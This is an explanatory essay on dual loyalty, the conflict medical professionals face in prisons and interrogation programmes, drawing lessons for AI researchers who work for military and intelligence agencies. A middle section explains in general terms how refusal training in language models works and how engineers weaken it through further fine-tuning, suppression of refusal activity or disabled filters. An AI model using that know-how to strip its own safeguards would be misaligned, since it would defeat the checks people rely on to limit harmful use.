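# Dual loyalty: what doctors in detention and interrogation teach about AI researchers in military and intelligence programmes

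## What is dual loyalty, and who faces it?

Dual loyalty is the conflict a professional faces when duties to the people their work affects clash with duties to a third party, often the state. The term comes from medicine. Doctors and nurses in prisons, armies and police stations look after patients and answer to an institution that wants something from those patients. AI researchers who build or adapt models for military and intelligence agencies face a partly similar conflict.

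A prison doctor in Jeddah, Saudi Arabia, faced this problem on 23 January 2015 when examining a prisoner who was due to be flogged. A court had sentenced the prisoner, the blogger Raif Badawi, to ten years in prison and 1,000 lashes, and he had received the first 50 in public two weeks earlier. Saudi doctors examine prisoners before such punishments. On 21 January, a committee of eight doctors had found that Badawi had high blood pressure and had advised against flogging him. The prison doctor, who had not seen him before, found him fit. According to Amnesty International's *Despite Medical Committee, Raif Remains at Risk* (2015), the doctor learned of the committee's advice and only then sent Badawi back to it instead of signing the papers. The committee's advice did not bind the authorities.

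### The 2002 definition

To describe cases like this one, the International Dual Loyalty Working Group defined dual loyalty as a conflict between what a clinician owes a patient professionally and what the clinician owes a third party, for example the state, an insurer or an employer. The obligation to the third party may be "express or implied, real or perceived". The advocacy organisation Physicians for Human Rights and the University of Cape Town convened the group in Durban in November 2000, after South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission had documented how health professionals served apartheid. Physicians for Human Rights published the group's findings in 2002 as *Dual Loyalty & Human Rights In Health Professional Practice*.

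Dual loyalty requires two obligations. Medical codes state the duty to the patient in absolute terms; the World Medical Association's international code requires "complete loyalty". The competing obligation may serve a legitimate interest, such as a prison's interest in keeping order or an army's in returning its wounded to the front.

Express obligations are easier to spot because they take the form of a contract, an order or a statute, such as the Malaysian law that requires medical oversight of caning. Implied obligations are harder to see. A doctor who works full-time in a prison, reports to its administrators and seldom meets outside colleagues can adopt the institution's views without being told to.

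The phrase "real or perceived" extends the definition to obligations that professionals only believe they have. The working group cites a physician in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, who worked for the US Department of Justice and therefore felt obliged not to deal directly with the illnesses of people exposed to nuclear waste. Her belief affected what she did for her patients, whether or not any rule required it.

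The group focused mainly on conflicts that end in a human rights violation. It sorted these into six kinds by what the health professional does, not by the reason the state gives.

1. Using medical skill to harm someone on the state's behalf. A man whom Venezuelan military intelligence tortured in Caracas in 1989 recalled that a doctor was present, that he had periods of rest, and that he received medication when his blood pressure rose too high.
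2. Bending a medical judgement to suit the state. In 1998 Germany wanted to send Bosnian refugees home, and officials considered the trauma specialists who assessed them too sympathetic. Police doctors with no expertise in trauma took over and overwhelmingly favoured repatriation.
3. Limiting or denying treatment, or information about treatment, to carry out a policy. A provincial health minister in South Africa ordered a clinic physician not to give rape victims anti-retroviral drugs, although the drugs were available free of charge.
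4. Passing confidential information to the authorities. Staff at a hospital in South Carolina tested pregnant women for cocaine and gave positive results to the police, without telling the women what might follow.
5. Carrying out evaluations in a way that violates rights. South African Airways used an HIV test to exclude applicants from cabin crew, with no public-health justification.
6. Keeping silent about abuse. Doctors and nurses in apartheid detention facilities saw torture and for the most part said nothing. Wendy Orr, a young physician who did report it, lost her position.

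The working group considered passive acceptance the most common form of complicity in torture. Its example from Uruguay shows how little this can involve. Physicians at Libertad Prison wrote up routine examinations and kept supplying this clinical information, although they knew the authorities used it to make prisoners suffer psychologically. The reports did not have to contain anything false or improper to be used this way.

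The working group collected its cases as illustrations, so they show that each kind of conflict occurs, in democracies as well as dictatorships, but not how often. Surveys give figures for some practices. In a Turkish survey the group cites, 58% of participating physicians thought that women were unwilling in at least half of all virginity examinations.

### Why saying "unfit" can also be taking part

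Badawi's case falls under the infliction of harm, even though the prison doctor would not have whipped him. Under the United Nations' 1982 principles of medical ethics, a doctor violates professional ethics by helping to certify a prisoner fit for a punishment that may damage health. The working group's guidelines for prisons rule out examinations that declare someone fit for caning, shackles or solitary confinement. The Council of Europe's anti-torture committee repeated the ban in a November 2025 standard, stating that staff who care for prisoners should never certify them fit for a disciplinary sanction.

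Iacopino (2015), a physician and senior adviser at Physicians for Human Rights, argued in *Health professionals have no role in Saudi blogger’s flogging case* that doctors who postpone a flogging still help to run it. His argument applies even to the doctors who found Badawi unfit, though they seem to have done him a favour. He reasoned that a system that inflicts pain in medically approved instalments needs someone to approve them. On this view, doctors do wrong by accepting the role of examiner, whatever they then find.

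However, doctors repeatedly pronounced Badawi unfit for flogging, and the authorities had still not administered the remaining 950 lashes when the British Journal of General Practice published *Who Is Raif Badawi?*. According to that article, outsiders could not tell whether the doctors were taking a principled stand at personal risk or helping an embarrassed government out of a difficulty. The article nevertheless condemned any medical involvement. If the findings did protect him, refusing to examine him would have removed that protection.

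The working group dealt with the same argument over female genital mutilation. Some doctors performed it in hospitals because the procedure was safer there. The group answered that women are better protected if nobody performs it, and that a doctor's participation helps to keep the practice going. This answer relies on an uncertain long-term benefit, and the woman or prisoner who needs help now may suffer for it. The prison guidelines reduce this problem somewhat. A doctor may not examine a prisoner in solitary confinement to approve more of it, but may treat that prisoner and press on medical grounds for the confinement to end. The doctor can therefore object as the patient's advocate without first agreeing to help decide who can be confined.

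### When the patient's interest may give way

Some departures from the patient's interest are largely uncontroversial. A doctor who assesses a claim for disability benefit may have to write an opinion that leads to its refusal. People accept this because nobody could settle such claims fairly without objective medical evidence. A doctor who diagnoses a communicable disease may have to notify the health authority even if the patient objects, because other people could catch it. Doctors may also breach confidentiality to protect someone else from harm.

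Codes that only promise complete loyalty give no useful guidance in these situations. Carnegie Council's *Conflicting Interests* (2001), an article about health workers who put the state's interests before their patients', called the lack of guidance potentially "an invitation to abuse" and gave the South Carolina hospital as an example. The staff there had set up the testing programme on their own initiative. At first they offered treatment to women who tested positive and referred those who refused it for prosecution; later, many women were not offered treatment. The US Supreme Court held that the tests violated the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches. No doctor or nurse faced even a disciplinary charge, and the staff did not appear to realise that they had compromised a duty.

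Under the working group's test, a departure is acceptable only if the weighing of interests is fair and transparent and the result is consistent with human rights. A properly run disability assessment passes because the claimant knows why the doctor is there, the same criteria apply to every claimant, and rejecting an unfounded claim violates nobody's rights. The South Carolina programme would fail on transparency even without the arrests.

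The human-rights part identifies abuses that can otherwise look like accepted medical practice. In the early 1990s, Russian doctors had to test all asylum-seekers and refugees for HIV and report positive results to the immigration service, which immediately interned those people. On paper, this was much like the accepted practice of reporting infectious diseases, but it was wrong because of what the state did with the reports.

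The group did not want doctors to apply this test alone. Under its general guidelines, a professional may depart from loyalty to the patient only within exceptions set by a competent standard-setting body, and must tell the patient about the departure. "Competent" here means knowledgeable about medical ethics and free of undue state influence, so a medical association controlled by a repressive government does not qualify. A law ordering the departure is not enough by itself. Where a competent body exists, a doctor can cite its rules when an official makes a demand. Where none exists, the doctor should, under the guidelines, press for proper rules before departing from the patient's interest. That takes time, and a doctor with a prisoner in the room may have to decide immediately. Ethicists also disagree about how far any exception can extend in detention or interrogation.

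### Two neighbouring ideas

A financial conflict of interest is different from dual loyalty. A surgeon who refers patients to a clinic she partly owns sets her own income against their welfare, but no outside authority claims her allegiance. The working group made this distinction, but money can be involved in either problem. If an insurer's payment rules push a doctor towards worse care, the conflict is one of dual loyalty, because a third party's interests are affecting the treatment. An AI researcher who owns shares in a company that sells to an army, and whose manager assigns work for that army, has both problems.

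In politics, "dual loyalty" usually means the suspicion that a citizen is secretly loyal to a foreign country. People have accused Jews, Catholics and Japanese Americans of it because of their origins or faith, and the US government removed and interned more than 100,000 Japanese Americans during the Second World War. Dual loyalty in the medical sense comes from the job itself and affects anyone who takes it.

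### Who faces it

Prison doctors are the most obvious group to face dual loyalty, but many other health professionals face it too. In *A Narrative Review of Dual Loyalty Conflicts in Custodial Settings*, Suh, Robinson and Kaplan (2025) drew on 63 studies and found the conflict in combat zones, military and government detention, immigration detention, psychiatric institutions, and jails and prisons. They also discussed ordinary hospitals, which in the United States treat more than 730,000 incarcerated adults a year, often with correctional officers present. Many health professionals in these hospitals would probably not describe themselves as having dual loyalties, but in one survey cited in the review, nearly half said they did not ask officers to leave during a history or examination, and 42% said they shared care plans with officers without a clear justification.

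All of them have a patient, however. The working group left out health policy-makers. It also left out public health workers with no clinical role, reasoning that work without a patient-clinician relationship raises different issues. An AI researcher who adapts a model for an intelligence agency has no patient either, so the medical definition only partly applies. The third party is easy to identify, but the person in the patient's place may be a stranger who never learns that the model exists.

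An AI researcher here is anyone who trains, adapts, tests or monitors AI models for the state or a company that supplies it. How much pressure the third party can apply depends a good deal on who employs the researcher. Four employment arrangements are common.

A civil servant works directly for a ministry or an intelligence agency, so the employer and the third party are the same. The obligation is explicit, but a civil servant can resign. In the United States, officials swear their oath to the Constitution and not to a superior, which gives a conscientious official at least something to appeal to.

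A soldier must stay until the term of service ends or the service agrees to an early release, and military law makes it a crime to disobey a lawful order. Of the four positions, the soldier's is closest to the military doctor's.

Contractors work for the agency, often in its building, but a private firm pays them, so they have two third parties to satisfy. The agency can ask the firm to take someone off the project, and the firm has little reason to object because it wants the next contract.

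The company employee works for a developer that sells models to many customers, including a security agency. This researcher can usually leave by giving up salary and shares, which makes the position look the freest. It is also the position where it is hardest to see how the work is used, because an engineer may improve a model for every customer and never find out what one of them did with it.

### Classification and clearance

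Secrecy accounts for much of that blindness. Governments classify information when they judge that its release would damage national security, and then restrict who may see it. The United States uses three levels, based on the damage expected from release: Confidential for damage, Secret for serious damage and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage.

A person needs a security clearance to see such material, and a government agency or an approved company has to sponsor the application. Investigators then look into the applicant's finances, criminal record, drug use and foreign contacts. Dual loyalty in the political sense can matter here, since relatives abroad or a second passport may delay or prevent a researcher's clearance. Successful applicants sign a non-disclosure agreement that still binds them after they leave the job, and unauthorised disclosure can be a crime.

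Researchers with a security clearance can see information at that level only if they need it for their work. Two cleared researchers may therefore adapt the same model for different offices without knowing about each other's projects. An uncleared colleague at the developer, perhaps one who trained the model, is not allowed to see what officials type into it on a classified network, whereas the prison doctor in Jeddah saw the prisoner in person.

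A clearance comes from the third party's side, the state, which can also withdraw it. A researcher whose job requires a clearance then loses the job. Doctors need permission to practise too, but in many countries it comes from a licensing body with some distance from the prison or army that employs them.

### How a model learns to refuse, and how people change that

Much of the protection against harmful uses of a model comes from training it to refuse. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and AI agents, consists of billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In the first stage of training, a computer adjusts the weights until the model predicts the next piece of text well across an enormous body of writing. At this stage the model doesn't reliably refuse anything, and it may continue a bomb recipe if given the opening.

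A model learns to refuse mostly in later training. The developer decides which requests it should decline, and staff or other models write sample requests with suitable answers, including some refusals. Training shifts the model's weights towards those answers. The model then produces several answers to the same request, and human raters, or another model following written rules, judge which is better. Reinforcement learning, or training by reward, makes answers like the preferred ones more likely. Because the model learns a tendency to refuse rather than a rule to look up, it may refuse a request in one wording and answer it in another. Developers usually add separate filters that screen requests and answers.

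Engineers can undo all of this by similar means. Further training on examples in which the model complies weakens its tendency to refuse, and surprisingly few examples can be enough. Engineers who hold the weights can also find the internal activity that accompanies refusals and suppress it. Or they can leave the weights unchanged, switch off the filters and rewrite the standing instructions sent with every request. An agency can do this work itself, without asking anyone, if the developer has published the weights. If the weights are private, the developer's own staff must make the changes or allow them, so an employee has to decide whether to do so.

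The usual measure of the change is the refusal rate, the share of requests that a model declines to carry out. Lowering it can serve a legitimate purpose. For example, a model trained for the general public might well refuse to translate a captured bomb-making manual for an analyst who needs it. But the retraining that helps her also helps everyone else with access to that version, including a colleague with a worse purpose. The researcher who did the retraining may lack the clearance to see either person's request.

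## How were doctors and psychologists drawn into abuse in detention and interrogation?

Unlike most AI researchers, doctors who work near interrogations can usually see the person their work affects, but this has protected detainees less than one might hope. The fullest evidence comes from South Africa in 1977 and from US detention after 2001, because inquests and official inquiries obtained testimony and internal papers from the people involved.

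### Steve Biko, 1977

Steve Biko, a former medical student who founded South Africa's Black Consciousness Movement, was 30 when police arrested him at a roadblock on 18 August 1977. They held him naked in solitary confinement, under a law that allowed indefinite detention. On 6 September they took him to the security police offices in Port Elizabeth for interrogation.

Two district surgeons, Ivor Lang and his superior Benjamin Tucker, were responsible for Steve Biko's medical care. District surgeons worked for the state. The law required them to look after detainees, but they were also under great pressure to support the police on grounds of national security, according to the Truth and Reconciliation Commission's *TRC Final Report* (1998). Both men had to explain themselves at an inquest two months after Biko's death. *The Doctors*, by the anti-apartheid writer Hilda Bernstein (1978), prints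 their testimony and the questions from Sydney Kentridge, who represented Biko's family.

On the morning of 7 September, Colonel Goosen of the security police sent for Lang because Biko would not speak. Lang noticed slurred speech, a staggering walk, a cut lip, a bruise on the chest and swollen hands, feet and ankles. He testified that he thought of a head injury at once, but he did not ask about one. He also did not ask Biko how he had got the cut and the bruise, though Goosen was out of the room for about half the examination.

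Goosen had already told Lang that Biko had gone for an officer with a chair and that the police had restrained him. He also mentioned that Biko had studied medicine, which Lang later conceded was probably a hint that Biko might be faking illness. At Goosen's request, Lang signed a certificate stating that he had found "no evidence of any abnormality or pathology". If Biko had lived and complained of assault in court, the police could have used that certificate against him. Lang accepted this when Kentridge put it to him, but said it had not crossed his mind at the time.

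The next day, Lang came back with Tucker. Biko was lying under blankets wet with urine, chained by one foot, and he complained of pain in his head and back. Tucker stroked the sole of his foot and thought the big toe might be turning upwards, which in an adult suggests damage to the brain or spinal cord. Tucker admitted at the inquest that the only question he had asked Biko was whether he had any complaints. The doctors had Biko moved to a prison hospital, where Colin Hersch, a specialist in private practice, examined him that night. Hersch found that the left big toe was definitely turning upwards. He had also gathered from the police that Biko was dangerous and might be pretending.

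On 9 September, Hersch drew fluid from Biko's spine to check for bleeding in the brain. The fluid contained blood. Someone had labelled the sample with a false name, Stephen Njelo, and Hersch said he did not know who.

By 10 September the doctors had two physical signs that were hard to fake. Mr Keeley, a neurosurgeon, advised them by telephone. Lang testified that Keeley saw no evidence of brain damage and thought observation would be enough, but Hersch testified that Keeley had agreed there was brain damage. Lang then wrote in the hospital notes that he and Hersch had found no pathology and that the spinal fluid was normal. He admitted to Kentridge that the first statement was false and called the second "incorrect". Lang also agreed to let Biko go back to the police.

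On 11 September, Biko collapsed in a police cell with froth at his mouth. Tucker examined him for about five minutes and recommended a hospital with trained staff. Goosen wanted a prison hospital instead, and Tucker gave in. The one they settled on was in Pretoria, some 700 miles away by road, and Tucker knew no medical attendant would travel with Biko. Police officers drove him there naked on the floor of a Land Rover, without medical records. A district surgeon in Pretoria gave him a vitamin injection and ordered a drip. Biko died on a cell floor on 12 September.

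Lang and Tucker deferred to the police, and medical ignorance does not explain why. When Kentridge asked what he would have done for a holidaymaker's child with the same signs, Lang said he would have insisted on a hospital immediately. Asked why he had not stood up for Biko, he replied that he did not know one could "override the decisions made by a responsible police officer". Bernstein's transcript attributes the same answer to Tucker. Years later, Tucker admitted that he had come to identify "too closely" with the interests of the state, and above all of the police, whom he met almost daily in his work. Moodley and Kling (2015), in *Dual Loyalties, Human Rights Violations, and Physician Complicity in Apartheid South Africa*, quote this admission and treat the case as a classic dual-loyalty conflict. They agree with two earlier ethicists that the conflict was hard only in the sense that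 doing what one ought to do can be hard.

It is less certain whether a firmer doctor would have saved Biko. Lang said he had the impression that Goosen would not allow Biko to go to hospital under any circumstances, but also that he believed Goosen would have agreed if a doctor had said Biko was definitely ill. One pathologist at the inquest thought treatment might have prevented the death. Another thought Biko was beyond help within six to eight hours of the injury, in which case only Lang's first examination could have come in time. The doctors knew none of this at the time.

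The Biko family's lawyers, in their closing argument (printed in Bernstein (1978) as *Counsel's Submission on behalf of the Biko Family*), described the doctors' relationship with Goosen as "subservience, bordering on collusion". The lawyers were arguing the family's case, and both doctors denied covering anything up. But the doctors had first discussed their evidence with the barrister acting for the police, which made their denials less convincing.

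South Africa reopened the inquest in 2025. Shakeera Holland, a forensic pathologist, testified that Biko's injuries dated from different times, some several days before his death (Blaauw, 2026, *Biko’s injuries point to repeated, brutal assaults over days, inquest hears*). If she is right, the single struggle that Goosen described cannot explain what the doctors saw. The court has not ruled on her evidence. A judge postponed the hearings indefinitely on 9 September 2026 at the request of Biko's family (Blaauw, 2026, *Biko family welcomes indefinite inquest postponement ‘with heavy hearts’*).

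The Truth and Reconciliation Commission looked beyond Lang and Tucker and found that, with few exceptions, district surgeons had failed to record complaints and evidence of torture. The few who did record them, it found, took no steps to stop the torture. Some withheld medical information or reported it wrongly. The commission also blamed the health department, the army, the police and the prisons for failing to give these doctors adequate training, support or ethical guidance. The medical council, which licensed doctors, investigated Lang and Tucker properly only after a court ordered it to. The commission pointed out that the council had readily acted against Aubrey Mokhoape, a doctor convicted of terrorism for resisting apartheid. The commission lacked the time and resources to reach findings on most of the individuals whom witnesses named, so its account describes a pattern but cannot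 show how many doctors took part.

### The consultation teams at Guantánamo

The district surgeons had a duty to treat Biko, but the US military created a job for clinicians that involved no treatment at Guantánamo Bay, its naval base in Cuba that began holding terrorism suspects in January 2002.

Paul Burney, an army psychiatrist, and John Leso, an army psychologist, arrived at Guantánamo in June 2002 expecting to help American soldiers cope with stress. Commanders instead assigned them and a psychiatric technician to the interrogation unit, where they became the first Behavioral Science Consultation Team. Burney later told investigators that nobody there really knew what the three were supposed to do.

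The Senate Armed Services Committee described the team's tasks in its inquiry into military detention, published in 2009. Members read detainees' files, built personality profiles from them and recommended interrogation strategies. They watched interrogations, told the interrogators how the detainee was reacting and suggested what to try next. They also trained interrogators in observation and interviewing. Under operating procedures from November, the team did not examine or treat detainees. The committee could not establish whether anyone had approved the procedures, but team members described their work the same way. By March 2005 a clinical psychologist headed the team, which belonged to the base's intelligence group, according to Joint Task Force-Guantanamo Bay's *Standard Operating Procedures for Behavior Science Consultation Team* (2005).

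A psychologist could advise an interrogator without any cruelty, for example by telling them to slow down, use a better translator or stop shouting. But in September 2002, the team went to Fort Bragg in North Carolina, where staff from the military's survival schools trained them. These schools run a course called SERE (survival, evasion, resistance and escape), in which instructors hood, slap and isolate American troops and deprive them of sleep to prepare them to withstand capture by an enemy that ignores the laws of war.

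On 2 October, Burney and Leso wrote a memo that sorted possible techniques into three categories of increasing severity. The harshest included interrogations of 20 hours a day, exposure to cold until the detainee shivered, and isolation without visits even from the medical staff treating him. Burney and Leso also wrote that building rapport worked best, and warned that harm from the techniques might appear months or years later. Burney told army investigators that commanders wanted harsher methods and that a memo without them would not have gone very far. Nine days after the memo, the base sent its superiors a formal request for new techniques, and Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, approved most of them on 2 December.

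When the committee's findings came out, its chairman, Senator Carl Levin, blamed senior officials, whose authorisations had "resulted in abuse" (PBS, 2009). Psychologists did not start this policy, but the team turned a general demand for harsher methods into a list that looked professional.

Gregg Bloche and Jonathan Marks, in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2005, described a US Southern Command policy of August 2002 under which detainees' communications with medical staff were not confidential. Staff had to pass on anything relevant to a military or national security mission. The consultation team could obtain health information and use it in advising interrogators. If a detainee mentioned a phobia at the clinic, his interrogators might therefore learn of it. Delegates of the International Committee of the Red Cross, who visited in June 2004, called the arrangement a flagrant violation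 of medical ethics. The Department of Defense rejected their conclusions.

The interrogation of Mohammed al-Qahtani is the best-documented example of clinicians at work in this system. Officials suspected that al-Qahtani, a Saudi, had been meant to join the hijackers of 11 September 2001. Guards had kept him in isolation since August 2002. By November, FBI agents had seen him talking to people who were not there and crouching under a sheet for hours. His intensive interrogation started on 23 November, and military investigators later found that interrogators had questioned him for 18 to 20 hours a day on 48 of 54 days.

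Interrogators kept a log, which *Time* magazine obtained in 2005. According to one entry, they put al-Qahtani in a swivel chair at the suggestion of "MAJ L" (Major Leso), to keep him awake and stop him fixing his eyes on one spot. Medical staff checked al-Qahtani's vital signs and gave him fluids through a drip. After one drip, interrogators refused to let him go to the toilet until he had wet himself. In early December, his heart rate fell to about 35 beats a minute. Doctors took him to hospital, scanned and monitored him, and released him when he had recovered, after which the interrogation resumed.

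Each of those medical acts could have been proper care, but together they kept al-Qahtani fit enough for more interrogation. Iacopino raised the same objection to postponing Badawi's flogging. Still, refusing to treat a heart rate of 35 would have put al-Qahtani's life at risk. If the log is complete on this point, the doctors' clearer failure was sending him back to interrogation without protest.

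Two generals who reviewed the treatment in 2005 found that its cumulative effect was degrading and abusive, but that it did not amount to prohibited inhumane treatment. But Susan Crawford, the official who decided which Guantánamo cases went to trial, concluded in 2009 that it met the legal definition of torture. She relied partly on its effect on the detainee's health, so the medical records that had helped the interrogation continue became evidence that it was torture.

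### The CIA's psychologists and doctors

The CIA ran a separate programme in secret prisons. The Senate's intelligence committee investigated it from 2007 to 2014, according to the Carl Levin Center's *Congress Investigates the Torture and Mistreatment of War Detainees*, and released a long summary in December 2014.

Two psychologists from the survival schools, James Mitchell and Bruce Jessen, designed much of the programme. Neither had conducted a real interrogation. They took methods the schools used on American trainees and proposed using them on detainees. They also proposed waterboarding, which only the Navy's school still used at the time. In waterboarding, interrogators pour water over a cloth on a strapped-down person's face so that he feels he is drowning.

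Jessen told Senate staff that physical coercion could be acceptable if it was lawful, if medical and psychological staff oversaw it, if someone outside the interrogation could stop it, and if it caused no long-term harm. He inferred from forty years of its use in training that it caused none. This inference is weak because trainees, unlike detainees, know that the instructors are on their side and that the course will soon end. Jessen acknowledged that nobody could know the long-term effects on detainees without a long-term study.

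In August 2002, Mitchell and Jessen waterboarded Abu Zubaydah, a Palestinian whom the CIA then believed to be a senior al-Qaeda figure, with medical staff present. During one session he became completely unresponsive, with bubbles rising through his open mouth. CIA headquarters had also instructed that his interrogation take priority over his medical care, and a bullet wound from his capture got worse.

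The Senate summary gives other examples of medical staff serving the interrogation. The CIA subjected at least five detainees to "rectal rehydration" or rectal feeding without a documented medical need, and a medical officer who took part described its effect on one man's behaviour approvingly. Mitchell and Jessen clearly violated role separation when they assessed whether detainees they had interrogated themselves, among others, were psychologically fit for further interrogation. The agency's medical office complained in 2003 that no professional would trust such assessments, but the two men kept working for the agency and in 2005 formed a company to run much of the programme.

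So the medical staff were not uniformly compliant, and they also pressed for limits on waterboarding. But they mostly argued about how to conduct the interrogations, and they continued to attend them.

The Senate committee's staff worked from more than six million pages of CIA documents and interviewed nobody, because a criminal investigation was under way. The CIA and the committee's Republican members disputed some of the summary's main conclusions, especially that the techniques had produced no unique intelligence. The dispute matters less for the summary's account of the doctors' conduct, which is based largely on the CIA's own cables and emails.

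### The American Psychological Association

By 2005, newspapers had reported on the consultation teams, and members of the American Psychological Association wanted to know whether such work was ethical. The association, which represents psychologists in the United States and writes their best-known ethics code, appointed a task force on ethics and national security. Six of the task force's nine voting members worked for the military or intelligence agencies or had close ties to them. One of the six was Colonel Morgan Banks, a senior army psychologist who helped to train and supervise the consultation teams.

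The task force met for one weekend in June 2005 and concluded that psychologists could ethically advise on interrogations under certain conditions. They must not take part in torture or other cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment, and must report any they learn of. They must not use information from a detainee's health record to his detriment or mix the roles of carer and adviser. But the task force did not list any forbidden techniques, and it declined to make international human rights law the standard, although some members wanted to. The association's board adopted the report within days under an emergency procedure, without waiting for its larger governing council.

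The task force gave psychologists a central role in keeping the process "safe, legal, and ethical for all participants". Military instructions for the consultation teams used a longer version, "safe, legal, ethical, and effective", which the association's leaders repeated when they defended the policy. A psychologist who must also make an interrogation effective has a reason to let it continue when the detainee's safety requires stopping it.

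Two of the non-military members, Jean Maria Arrigo and Michael Wessells, later turned against the process, and Arrigo made her records of the discussions public. After the journalist James Risen published emails suggesting that the association had worked closely with the government, the association hired David Hoffman, a former federal prosecutor, in November 2014 to investigate. His team examined more than 50,000 documents and interviewed about 150 people, but he could not compel testimony and had no access to classified material.

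Hoffman reported in July 2015 that the association's ethics director, Stephen Behnke, and other officials had colluded with Department of Defense officials to keep the association's guidelines from restricting military psychologists more than the department's own rules already did. Behnke had privately worked out wording with Banks and drafted most of the task force's report himself. Hoffman concluded that the association's officials mainly wanted to please the department, which employs many psychologists and had supported the profession for decades. He found no evidence that they knew of specific abuse, but he thought they had strong reasons to suspect it and avoided finding out. Within weeks of Hoffman's report, the association barred psychologists from national security interrogations.

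Behnke, Banks and others whom Hoffman criticised rejected the report, and several of them sued for defamation in 2017. Their main objection was that the department had already banned abusive interrogation by 2005, partly through the efforts of the psychologists Hoffman accused, and that he had overlooked or misread the policies that proved it. If they were right, guidelines that matched the military's rules would not have permitted abuse, and the professional body's contact with the department, a large employer of its members, would have been ordinary consultation.

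This objection weakens any suggestion that the task force set out to license torture, as much press coverage of the report implied. But it does not answer the finding about independence. If the association's ethics rules only repeat the department's, they give a psychologist nothing to appeal to when the department's rules are bad or change. The list of techniques in force at Guantánamo, dating from April 2003, still allowed isolation.

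### What drew them in

Some mechanisms recur in these episodes. None alone is enough to make a clinician harm someone, and most seem reasonable at first.

The consultation teams relied on the idea that **an adviser who treats nobody has no patient**. Kentridge could corner Tucker because Tucker had to admit that Biko was his patient, but a consultation-team psychologist could have answered that he had none. David Tornberg, a senior health official at the Department of Defense, argued in 2005 that a doctor who takes part in interrogation is not functioning as a physician. Wouter Basson, the doctor who ran apartheid South Africa's chemical and biological weapons programme, told a disciplinary hearing that he had acted as a soldier and had no doctor-patient relationship with the people he harmed, as Moodley and Kling recount. Role separation protects detainees' trust in the doctors who treat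 them, but here it also gave clinicians who treated nobody an excuse. An AI researcher who has never had a patient could use the same excuse.

A second mechanism was **reliance on government lawyers**. In July 2002, lawyers briefed a group of officers for about half an hour before survival-school instructors trained them. The officers learned that they could use every technique on the course except waterboarding, which needed prior approval, and that torture could carry the death penalty. For clinicians, the legal advice was partly circular, because lawyers and clinicians each treated the other's involvement as evidence that the techniques were acceptable. In August 2002, Justice Department lawyers approved the CIA's techniques on the understanding that medical staff would be present and could stop a session. At Guantánamo, the base's lawyer also recommended medical and behavioural review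 before interrogators used the harsher methods. But when the Justice Department relied on the CIA's medical office again in 2005, a medical officer objected that the office had never vetted the techniques. It had joined the programme on the understanding that lawyers had already found them legal and safe.

**Small steps** led Jessen into abuse in 2002. In April, he drafted a plan for exploiting detainees, but thought that survival-school psychologists should observe and advise, not be in the room with interrogators and detainees. In July, his agency taught its methods to officers leaving for Afghanistan. Its deputy commander noted that taking part in interrogations would fall outside the agency's charter and would need a decision from the defence secretary. That month, the agency lent Jessen to another part of government, and by August he was waterboarding a man. Lang also moved by stages.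 He certified on 7 September that nothing was wrong, so an honest entry on 10 September would have shown that the certificate was false.

**Secrecy** kept information from people who might have objected. Laboratory staff did not know they were handling Biko's spinal fluid because it carried a false name. Survival-school staff were told to avoid linking their agency to the July training. South Africa's military medical service told the Truth and Reconciliation Commission about three psychology projects but would not describe them, citing national security. The commission's chapter on the health sector, *Institutional Hearing*, also describes a conscripted doctor who saw abuses at an army base in Namibia. His commandant warned him that he would disappear if he spoke. He wrote to the Surgeon-General anyway, but the head of psychiatry, who had promised to deliver the report, never did. Secrecy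 also makes it hard to establish the facts later. Blaauw (2026) reported in *Biko inquest investigator tells of missing records, incomplete dockets* that the officer who reinvestigated Biko's death from 2021 found police files with pages missing and others that broke off midway.

**Career dependence** often influenced doctors and psychologists in subtler ways than a threat of dismissal. In 1980, students in Cape Town asked Frances Ames, a professor of neurology, to speak at a protest over the medical council's refusal to discipline Lang and Tucker. Hours before the meeting, a hospital superintendent told her that she was a provincial servant and could not take part in political activities. Professors like her got most of their pay from the state. Lang kept his post and later succeeded Tucker as chief district surgeon. Mitchell and Jessen had a more direct financial interest, since the CIA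 had paid their company about $81 million by the time the agency ended the contract in 2009. Burney and Leso were army officers and could not simply resign.

Clinicians found it harder to resist when **professional rules were adjusted to suit the employer**. A psychologist under pressure can normally say that the profession forbids what the commander wants, but after July 2005 the commander could reply that the profession had approved it. The association's 2002 ethics code had already allowed members to follow the law or a governing authority when they could not resolve an ethical conflict, though Hoffman did not find that anyone had written this clause with interrogation in mind. In South Africa, the rules were sound but the professional bodies failed to apply them. The national medical association supported the council's decision to clear Lang and Tucker, and implied that doctors who wanted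 the case reopened had political motives.

The last mechanism, **presence justified as restraint**, especially attracts conscientious people, who stay because someone worse might replace them or because a detainee is safer with a clinician in the building. Sometimes they are right. Michael Gelles, the chief psychologist of the Navy's criminal investigation service, learned in late 2002 how interrogators were treating al-Qahtani and objected. His director took the matter to Alberto Mora, the Navy's top lawyer, who threatened to put his objections in writing. Rumsfeld withdrew his approval of the harsher techniques on 15 January 2003. Gelles later sat on the association's task force, and his case is probably the best evidence for its claim that psychologists can keep interrogations safe. But he worked outside the consultation team, for criminal investigators, who had their own chain of command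 and wanted evidence that would stand up in court. Burney and Leso reported to the commanders who wanted harsher methods, and their warnings about lasting harm did not stop Rumsfeld from approving the techniques.

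## May a professional ever put the state before the person affected?

What Lang wrote about Biko is wrong under almost every ethical position, so torture cases show little about how the positions differ. They differ when the state wants something reasonable. Participants at a Washington workshop on military doctors discussed one such case in September 2008, and the Institute of Medicine's *Military Medical Ethics* (2009) records the discussion.

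A homemade bomb knocks an American soldier unconscious without penetrating his skull. After six weeks of treatment he is stable and can function, but he still has fatigue, disturbed sleep and daily headaches. A second blast would probably put him at higher risk of lasting impairment and post-traumatic stress. His doctor must recommend whether he goes back on patrol. In one version he is eager to go and insists he understands the risk, and his officers say they need him but apply no pressure. In the other version he asks for a different job. The doctor suspects he is exaggerating, though the injury clearly still affects him considerably. The unit is short of experienced soldiers, replacements are months away, and commanders press the doctor hard to approve his return.

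### Undivided loyalty to the patient

The World Medical Association, a federation of national medical associations, takes the strictest position. Doctors who make its Geneva pledge promise to put the patient's health first. Under its Tokyo declaration on torture, "no motive, whether personal, collective or political, shall prevail" over the duty to relieve distress. The association also regards medical ethics in armed conflict as "identical" to medical ethics in peacetime, in a line Wilson quotes in *Dual Loyalty*. In 2022 it softened its wording somewhat, replacing the older promise of complete loyalty with a "primary duty" to individual patients and adding a responsibility to the wider population.

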